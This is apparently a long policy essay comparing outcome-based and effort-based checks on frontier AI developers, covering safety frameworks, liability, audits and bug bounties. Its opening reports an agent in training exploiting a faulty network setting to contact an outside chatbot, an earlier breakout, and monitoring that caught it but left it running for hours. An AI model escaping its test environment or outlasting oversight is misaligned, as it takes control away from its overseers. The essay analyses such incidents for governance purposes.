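Some of OpenAI's measures do have to produce results. The company uses teams of its strongest models to attack the barriers around its research computers, and an escape would show that the barriers had failed. It has also built a control system that must halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures test individual safeguards by their outcomes, and a safety case built on such tests would be more informative than one that only listed the safeguards. But the stop system helps only if somebody notices the danger and gives the order in time.

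日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. A reviewer who checked only whether monitoring was in place would have missed this delay. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

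OpenAI has not publicly described a safety case that its reviewers rejected. The September pause followed an incident. It had also paused some training in August, after the July breakout and amid concern that its next model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest category of cyber capability. OpenAI has therefore stopped work after bad results and amid concern about a dangerous capability, which suggests that its decisions do not depend only on whether staff followed the procedure.

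In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for resolving disputes and publishing findings. Unlike the regulator of a British oil platform, these assessors have no legal power to keep a model from operating.

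## How AI companies rewrote their own safety commitments

When no outsider can stop a developer, the developer's own promises matter more. The most important are in its frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. The frameworks are voluntary and the companies can revise them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done.

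### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy was a set of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause. It later described this as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment was about outcomes, but Anthropic would meet it by installing the listed safeguards, which is a test of effort.

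The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, moved partly towards judging results. Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" by replacing lists of controls with standards that the safeguards had to meet. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of a dangerous capability.

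Other changes in that version loosened the company's obligations. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits several small failures to follow the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used one set of tests that was not designed to establish the required safety margin. It judged that these posed minimal risk. The new version allowed six months between rounds instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, but the company was also relaxing rules it had just failed to meet.

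In March 2025 Anthropic gave up a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft. Days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, under the narrowed standard.

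### What version 3 still promises

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, and version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also adds requirements for a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

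The table compares the commitments before the rewrite with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Safeguards must "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Anthropic reports the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it |
| Safeguards not ready | An implied duty to pause | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
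| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" ASL-3 protections |
| Theft of a model by a foreign state | A higher security standard, never clearly defined | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | An "affirmative case" that the risks are acceptable | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument", plus a list of projects for Anthropic |

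Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are mostly outcome tests. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan instead lists measures, including access controls, security controls and filters at least as robust as its first ones. Anthropic commits to these measures but only expects to meet the recommended standard, saying it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers adapt.

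Anthropic can meet even its promise to keep up the measures described in a risk report by tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations instead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This is explicitly a test of effort, since the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

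The roadmap contains "public goals" that are "not hard commitments", though some of them concern results. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards, at least as effective as everyone in its bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run that year on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic could have missed this goal, and had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it. But the goal measured how well Anthropic tests its safeguards, not how much risk remains, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

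### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some circumstances, which an appendix on competitors sets out.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
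| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

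Anthropic's policy promises delay in two cases. When Anthropic is clearly ahead, it has to meet something close to an outcome test. When all its competitors are careful, it has to match them, much as a doctor has to follow the customary practice of the profession. If three competitors are about to build highly capable models and only two can show that the risk is contained, neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic gave a race against at least one careless competitor as its reason for rewriting the policy.

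The first two promises also depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, so two years of progress in one year would multiply it by 9², or 81.

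In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In Anthropic's example, that would be

9^1.97 ≈ 76

instead of 81. It is hard to believe that anyone can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

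On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both can be true, but the filing does not name the future models or give a date. Meeting the threshold calls for security research, more systematic alignment assessments and comprehensive records of AI development. It doesn't require a pause unless one of the conditions about competitors also holds.

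### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it released version 3.0.

The first reason was that the capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. This ambiguity explains well why the thresholds failed to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the duty to pause, because Anthropic had been able to handle doubtful cases by adopting the safeguards anyway.

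Anthropic also cited competition as a reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had not stepped in to prevent this.

Finally, some safeguards that higher levels might require were beyond what any one company could achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Demanding requirements could also distort Anthropic's judgement, because if crossing a threshold would force the company to pause, it had an incentive to conclude that its model had not crossed it.

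The dates lend some support to that worry. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about misalignment. Anthropic added that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic may have been fixing a rule that encouraged wishful thinking, or removing one that was about to apply. In its favour, it had already published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the policy did not require an affirmative case.

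Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote their assessment for the research organisation GovAI but give their own views, at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but came to see it more positively. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, and preferred honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

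Their most useful observation is that the new policy reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or others do the same. When it is uncertain about competitors, the weaker duty now applies instead of the stronger one, much as if the burden of proof had shifted.

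Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. Both suggestions are effort tests. They are easier to meet and check than a limit on risk, but a company could meet them and still release a dangerous model.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement's signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

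The texts support the word "weakened", since a duty to pause became a readiness to consider pausing. "Quietly" is less fair to version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and explained publicly. It better fits the November decision about the research threshold, for which Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's policy always contained an exception for competition. In 2023 this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause imminent catastrophe. From 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Defenders of the rewrite can therefore argue that Anthropic did not break a promise, because its duty to pause was never unconditional.

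Version 3.4 weakens that defence, because it describes a world in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, and then adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". So Anthropic apparently relied on its general power to amend the policy, which doesn't depend on what competitors do, rather than on the exception. Because it had that power, Anthropic did not violate its own rules, but it could also drop the duty to pause whenever it chose.

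Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, partly conceded the point. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". People who read the policy that way have reason to feel misled. Still, the company made the change openly and gave its reasons, so this was a deliberate retreat from an outcome test.

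### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored a model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or lower. This was an outcome test, although OpenAI's staff did the scoring. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI instead sorts models by capability and judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

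Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for a hold on development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, though the company could also respond with other measures, such as more precise tests. In February 2025, the company described some safeguards as recommendations to the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It also added duties, extending safety case reviews to some large internal deployments in the September 2025 version. In early 2026, Anthropic also turned some of its commitments into recommendations to the industry.

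The strictest wording is in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which 16 companies, including these three, accepted at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define in advance when a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The text makes no exception for competition, so it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position that it cannot commit alone to the safeguards it considers necessary.

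But the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds and define them by a model's capabilities or by the safeguards in place instead of by an estimate of risk. A company that defines an intolerable risk as a dangerous capability without certain safeguards can keep its promise by installing those safeguards. It can also change the definition later. The commitments are voluntary, and no court or regulator decides whether a company has kept them.

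### Safeguards and pauses in practice

The companies have held back their own models several times, which suggests they still care about results. But it matters whether a commitment required them to.

In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its new model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, and adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its policy left it little choice. Since 2024 the company had needed an affirmative case that a model was well short of the threshold, and it could not make one for this model. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better filters. This is good evidence that a voluntary commitment can work, at least when keeping it is not too great a burden for the company.

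In September 2026, OpenAI paused after an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for models in its highest capability category, but it has no comparable rule for an agent that gets out of its test environment, so the pause looks voluntary. The August pause was closer to a requirement, because OpenAI was concerned that its next model might reach the highest category.

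In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company's policy allows such a delay but does not appear to have required it.

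Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post, asked whether the company might have finished the first stage of training for one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

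The delay also weakens the argument from competition, because Anthropic delayed alone in November after arguing in February that it could not promise to pause alone. A company can evidently survive a six-week delay. That does not show that it could survive a year's pause while it built defences against foreign spies, but Anthropic could have kept a duty to delay for a limited time.

The companies made all these decisions in response to danger, so they still pay attention to risk. But the two pauses in late 2026 seem to have depended on the companies' judgement at the time. Their leaders could decide differently next time without breaking any promise.

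### How a company's policy becomes evidence in court

A voluntary framework can still have legal consequences. In a negligence suit, American courts generally let the plaintiff present the defendant's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. The rules are not conclusive, partly because treating them as conclusive would leave a company that set itself high standards worse off than one that set none.

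Suppose a developer tests its model in January. In April an update gives the model a dangerous ability that the tests would have caught, and in May a criminal uses that ability. If the developer's policy requires tests every three months, a claimant can show that the developer broke its own rule. If the policy allows six months between tests, as Anthropic's did after the 2024 revision, the developer can show that it complied, even though its conduct and the harm are the same.

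One company's policy also affects lawsuits against others. If four out of five developers test every six months, the fifth looks careless when it tests once a year. If all five switch to once a year, the comparison no longer helps the victim. The amended SB 1047 would have written this kind of comparison into law.

Courts can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the forecast of a storm they could have avoided, and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* judgment, held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge can see what a radio does, but to find that the whole AI industry tests too little, a court would need experts who can say what better tests would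 have found, and many of those experts work for the developers.

Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law penalises developers for departing from their own frameworks. Anthropic addresses such legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is not necessarily the document a state would enforce.

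This gives companies a reason to write cautiously. A firm promise of safety can support a lawsuit if it proves false. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI allege that its safety claims proved false. A statement of goals carries less legal risk, whatever the company's reasons for choosing it.

But Anthropic's new policy may also help people who sue it. The company published recommendations that go further than its own commitments, showing which precautions it thinks would keep catastrophic risks low. After a disaster, a claimant could quote these recommendations to show that Anthropic knew of a better safeguard and didn't use it. Anthropic would presumably reply that the safeguard was too costly to adopt alone, and the court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have adopted it anyway.

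## Audits and bounties as tests of developers

A developer's safety policy is worth more to outsiders if someone independent checks it, whether an auditor or a person looking for flaws to earn a bounty. Financial auditors have checked companies for well over a century, and their history shows how judging results can turn into judging how much care was taken.

### What a financial auditor promises

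In the early 1890s, the manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill, an English company, overstated its stocks of cotton and yarn four years in a row. The company was losing money, but its accounts showed profits and it paid dividends. The auditors had taken the value of the stock from a summary that the manager had signed, and this was noted on the balance sheet. Other books recorded how much cotton the mill had bought and how much yarn it had sold. If the auditors had compared these records with the manager's figures, they would have discovered the fraud.

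A judge ordered the auditors to make good the dividends, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in 1896. *The Duties of Auditors*, a Hawke's Bay Herald article from that July, reports that Lindley, one of the appeal judges, held that an auditor "is not an insurer" and owes only reasonable care and skill. Everyone trusted the manager and nothing had aroused suspicion, so the auditors could rely on the manager's figures. Another judge, Lopes, called the auditor a watchdog but not a bloodhound. Chandler (1998), in *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*, says this is probably the best-known quotation in the literature on auditing.

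The errors in the accounts did not by themselves make the auditors liable. The Supreme Court of Canada followed the same reasoning in *Guardian Insurance Company of Canada v. Sharp* (1940). A cashier at an advertising company had stolen $6,756.41 over several years. The names on the bank deposit slips did not match those in the cash book, so comparing the two line by line might have exposed the thefts. The court excused the auditors because careful auditors did not usually make that comparison, and several expert witnesses thought it unreliable. It gave the profession's custom more weight than Hand had given the tug owners' custom in *The T.J. Hooper*.

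Auditors of American listed companies now work under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Lopes had let auditors assume that trusted employees were honest, but under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* they must assume neither honesty nor dishonesty. They must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. *AS 1000* defines this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, which auditors reach "through the application of due professional care". The auditor's opinion is therefore about a result, the fairness of the accounts, but confidence in that opinion comes from following a careful process.

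A standard can require more care from auditors without requiring them to give a guarantee. When the PCAOB proposed this standard, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, objected that parts of it would expand auditors' responsibilities and confuse investors about how much assurance they were getting (CAQ 2023).

### How inspectors grade the auditors

The PCAOB also inspects audits. Its inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, which is a separate question from whether the accounts were right. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in 3 of the 64 audits the inspectors reviewed. In one, the firm had tested too small a sample of a client's revenue. The report lists no audit in which the opinion had turned out to be incorrect, but inspectors often cannot tell, because they see the auditor's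 files and the client's public disclosures, not the client's own books.

The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms combined was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives much higher 2025 rates for two smaller firms, 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

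The largest firms may not have improved as much as their inspection results suggest. The CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) credits them with fixing problems that earlier inspections had found. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The inspectors may have become more lenient, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation. The PCAOB warns that its samples are not representative and that results are not necessarily comparable between years.

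The deficiency rate can't settle the dispute, because it measures how careful the regulator judges the auditors to have been. Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, would be a better check on results, but they too depend on somebody discovering the errors.

### New York City's bias audits

An audit can measure a result without anyone having to act on it. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test each tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

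The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is

0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5

None of these duties sets a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. An employer that never commissioned an audit has broken the law even if its tool treats everyone equally. A low ratio may still embarrass the employer or help someone who sues for discrimination, but compliance with Local Law 144 depends on whether the employer had the audit done and disclosed it.

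Even that was hard to enforce. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including having employers demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

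In this case officials had the documents and apparently still missed most of the problems, even though procedures are supposed to be easier to check than results.

### What auditors in Illinois will check

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Cooley (2026) suggests that the law may begin a phase in which regulators want outside verification as well as disclosure. The auditor will mostly verify procedure. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the task as auditing the developer's compliance with the act and assessing its internal compliance controls.

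The table shows the steps from the public's question about one release to the auditor's answer. The committee is invented, but a developer could well write such a rule into its framework.

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Public concern | Could this model help to cause a catastrophe? |
| The act | Has the developer published and followed a framework for assessing and reducing that risk? |
| The developer's framework | Before release, did a safety committee review the test results and find the safeguards adequate? |
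| The auditor's work | Did the committee meet, see the results and record its decision? |
| The auditor's report | Did the developer substantially comply? |

In the second row, legislators turn a concern about the model into a duty to have a framework and follow it. If the committee misread the test results, the auditor could still truthfully report compliance. Legislators wrote this duty as an effort test from the start, so it is not evidence of a drift from judging results to judging effort. The danger is that the public will take "passed its audit" to mean "safe".

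What an audit can test depends heavily on how the developer words its framework. If the framework promised that a filter would block 99% of the requests in a fixed test set, the auditor could run the test, and the developer would fail if the filter blocked only 97%, however hard it had tried. The act allows such promises but does not require them.

In the version the Senate passed, the section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that auditors check also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To apply the ban, an auditor has to ask whether the model is as safe as the developer claims, which is a question about results. But the ban has the same exception as California's for reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor's finding again depends on how careful the developer was.

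The act does more to keep the auditor independent and informed. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

- The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

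- The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Few firms may be able to audit AI developers. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. They advise developers to prepare by documenting things like board oversight, the appointment of a chief safety officer and procedures for escalating incidents, all of which an auditor could confirm without running the model.

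### Proposals for more demanding audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify a company's safety claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditors would choose their own measurements instead of just confirming the company's, and would try to break safeguards as an attacker would.

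The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on a particular system, with limited access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits of this kind. At the second, auditors spend at least several months, interview staff across the company and repeat a sample of its internal tests. The third would give them full access to all models over several years, and the fourth would be continuous and thorough enough to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but consider the top two not yet feasible.

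A higher level means that the auditor is more confident in their conclusion, not that the company is safer. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Much of the extra work would produce evidence about results. An auditor who repeats a dangerous-capability test learns something about the model that they could not learn from committee minutes. But a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company. A developer may run a well-protected public chatbot alongside an internal model with fewer restrictions, or change a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to state the conditions under which their findings hold, so that a finding lapses when those conditions change.

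Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could turn into box-ticking, and they treat financial auditing as both a model and a warning. Accounting scandals such as Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. AI auditors would easily end up in the same position, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues suggest urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors, and creating a body like the PCAOB to supervise them. People would then have to judge whether the supervisor had become lenient, as the dispute over the 2025 inspections shows.

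Even a thorough audit needs a standard. If that standard is a company's own policy or the industry's best practice, the auditor can establish that the developer does what careful developers do, but not whether this makes the risk acceptable. Reviewers of safety cases have found it hard to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

### Safe harbours for audited developers

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept audits. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) uses "the carrot" to mean immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as independent audits and disclosure. In principle, a company that doesn't fear lawsuits can be open about its practices, which lets others help prevent harm. This would answer Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating dangers.

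Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that juries are badly placed to define reasonable care because they are not experts and decide only after someone has been hurt. By the time a case reaches court, the technology has changed so much that companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date and companies to have clear ways to meet it in advance. It acknowledges that injured people must still be able to take their case to court, but has not explained how it would reconcile the two aims.

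Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, describes two bargains. In one, developers accept a central regulator, public or private, in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. In the other, the industry or a standards body defines best practices, and a company that meets them is effectively safe from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance. Ball also thinks that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If so, the public gives up little by waiving liability for those risks, provided the standards are good.

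Ball concedes that the first bargain has the usual political problems of a central regulator. The second bargain may not last, because courts have gradually eroded such limits on liability in the past. Ball would rather let companies and their customers divide most ordinary risks by contract, but a contract cannot bind injured people who did not sign it.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it makes an auditor's mistake much more harmful. In New York, an employer whose published audit was defective gained little from the city's failure to notice. If publishing an audit had also given immunity, people the tool had harmed could have lost their claims. Developers would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, because they would be buying legal protection as well as a report.

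An audit can also go out of date before the immunity it earned expires. Suppose an auditor approves a developer in January and the immunity lasts a year. In April the developer gives its model new tools that let it act on customers' computers, and in June the model destroys a customer's records. The developer would be immune even though nobody had audited the model with those tools. Immunity that lapsed after every significant change would avoid this, but developers change their systems so often that it might then be worth little to them.

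Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbour that would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow best practice. They want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. A developer could still show its audit to a court as evidence of reasonable care, which would give the developer some of the predictability Fathom wants, but an injured person could still argue that the auditor had missed something.

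### What a bounty pays for

A bounty looks like the opposite of a procedural audit. Brundage and colleagues present bug bounties as an extension of penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system instead of working through a checklist. A bounty is a pure outcome test for searchers, who earn nothing unless they can show a flaw.

A bounty does not test the developer's results. A successful claim proves that a flaw existed, but if nobody claims the reward, the developer can show only that it invited people to search. How strong that evidence is depends on the programme's terms.

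In a hypothetical bounty programme, a developer offers $20,000 to the first person who gets its public chatbot to answer all ten dangerous biology questions on a list. Participants must apply and keep their findings confidential.

- **Scope** decides where people look. The programme covers the public chatbot, so it says nothing about the version that business customers use or the models that only staff can reach.

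- **Severity** decides what counts as a flaw. Requiring all ten answers rules out lucky single successes. But somebody who gets nine earns nothing, although nine answers might be enough for an attacker.

- **Payment** decides who bothers to search. If a skilled person expects to spend 200 hours for a 5% chance of winning, the expected reward is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, or $5 an hour. It would take a reward of $400,000 to bring that to $100 an hour.

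Each of these terms has a sensible purpose. Confidentiality, for example, keeps a working attack away from criminals while the company repairs the filter. But a developer could use the same terms to make a successful claim unlikely without making the model safer. The total a programme has paid out is also hard to interpret, because a large sum could mean that the product has many flaws or that the company attracts good searchers and pays them fairly.

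### When nobody claims the reward

Let q be the chance, before the programme starts, that the system has a flaw that would qualify for the reward. Let d be the chance that searchers would find and report such a flaw if it existed. If nobody makes a claim, the chance that there is a flaw becomes

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose that q is 50%. If searchers would find an existing flaw 30% of the time, the result is

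0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

so an unclaimed reward has hardly changed the picture. The table adds a more effective search and a system that people had more reason to distrust.

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After no claim, if searchers find 30% of flaws | After no claim, if searchers find 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

For a system that probably had a flaw to begin with, even an excellent search that finds nothing leaves the odds close to even.

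Repeating a weak search raises the chance of finding a flaw only slowly. If each search has a 30% chance of finding an existing flaw, seven independent searches will all miss it about 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). Later searches add much less if the same people use the same methods again.

A developer could try to measure d instead of guessing it. Suppose its own testers find 20 flaws and leave them in a test copy of the system, and outside searchers then find 6 of them. That suggests a detection rate of about 30% for flaws of that kind. The rate for flaws the developer's testers missed is probably lower, because those are likely to be harder to find. In October 2026, Anthropic compared its internal search method with its bounty programme and learned which worked better, but not how many flaws both had missed.

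Lawmakers could use bounties to test either effort or results. If a law only required developers to run a bounty, a company could comply with a small reward and a narrow scope. A law could instead let a regulator set the terms and forbid a release until searchers had failed to win a large reward for, say, three months. If someone broke the safeguards in that time, the developer would have to delay the release, however much work it had put into them.

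## Liability rules in other fields that drifted or held

AI law has no long record of rules that judge results, but other fields do. For decades, reactor operators, oil companies, employers and airlines have had to pay for certain kinds of harm no matter how careful they were. Companies that lose their customers' data have not faced such a rule, although a data breach seems at least as easy to judge by its result.

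### Data breaches

In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had published the national tax agency's data on more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued the agency. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared criminals might blackmail, assault or kidnap her. She lost at first, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court whether the breach itself was enough to prove that.

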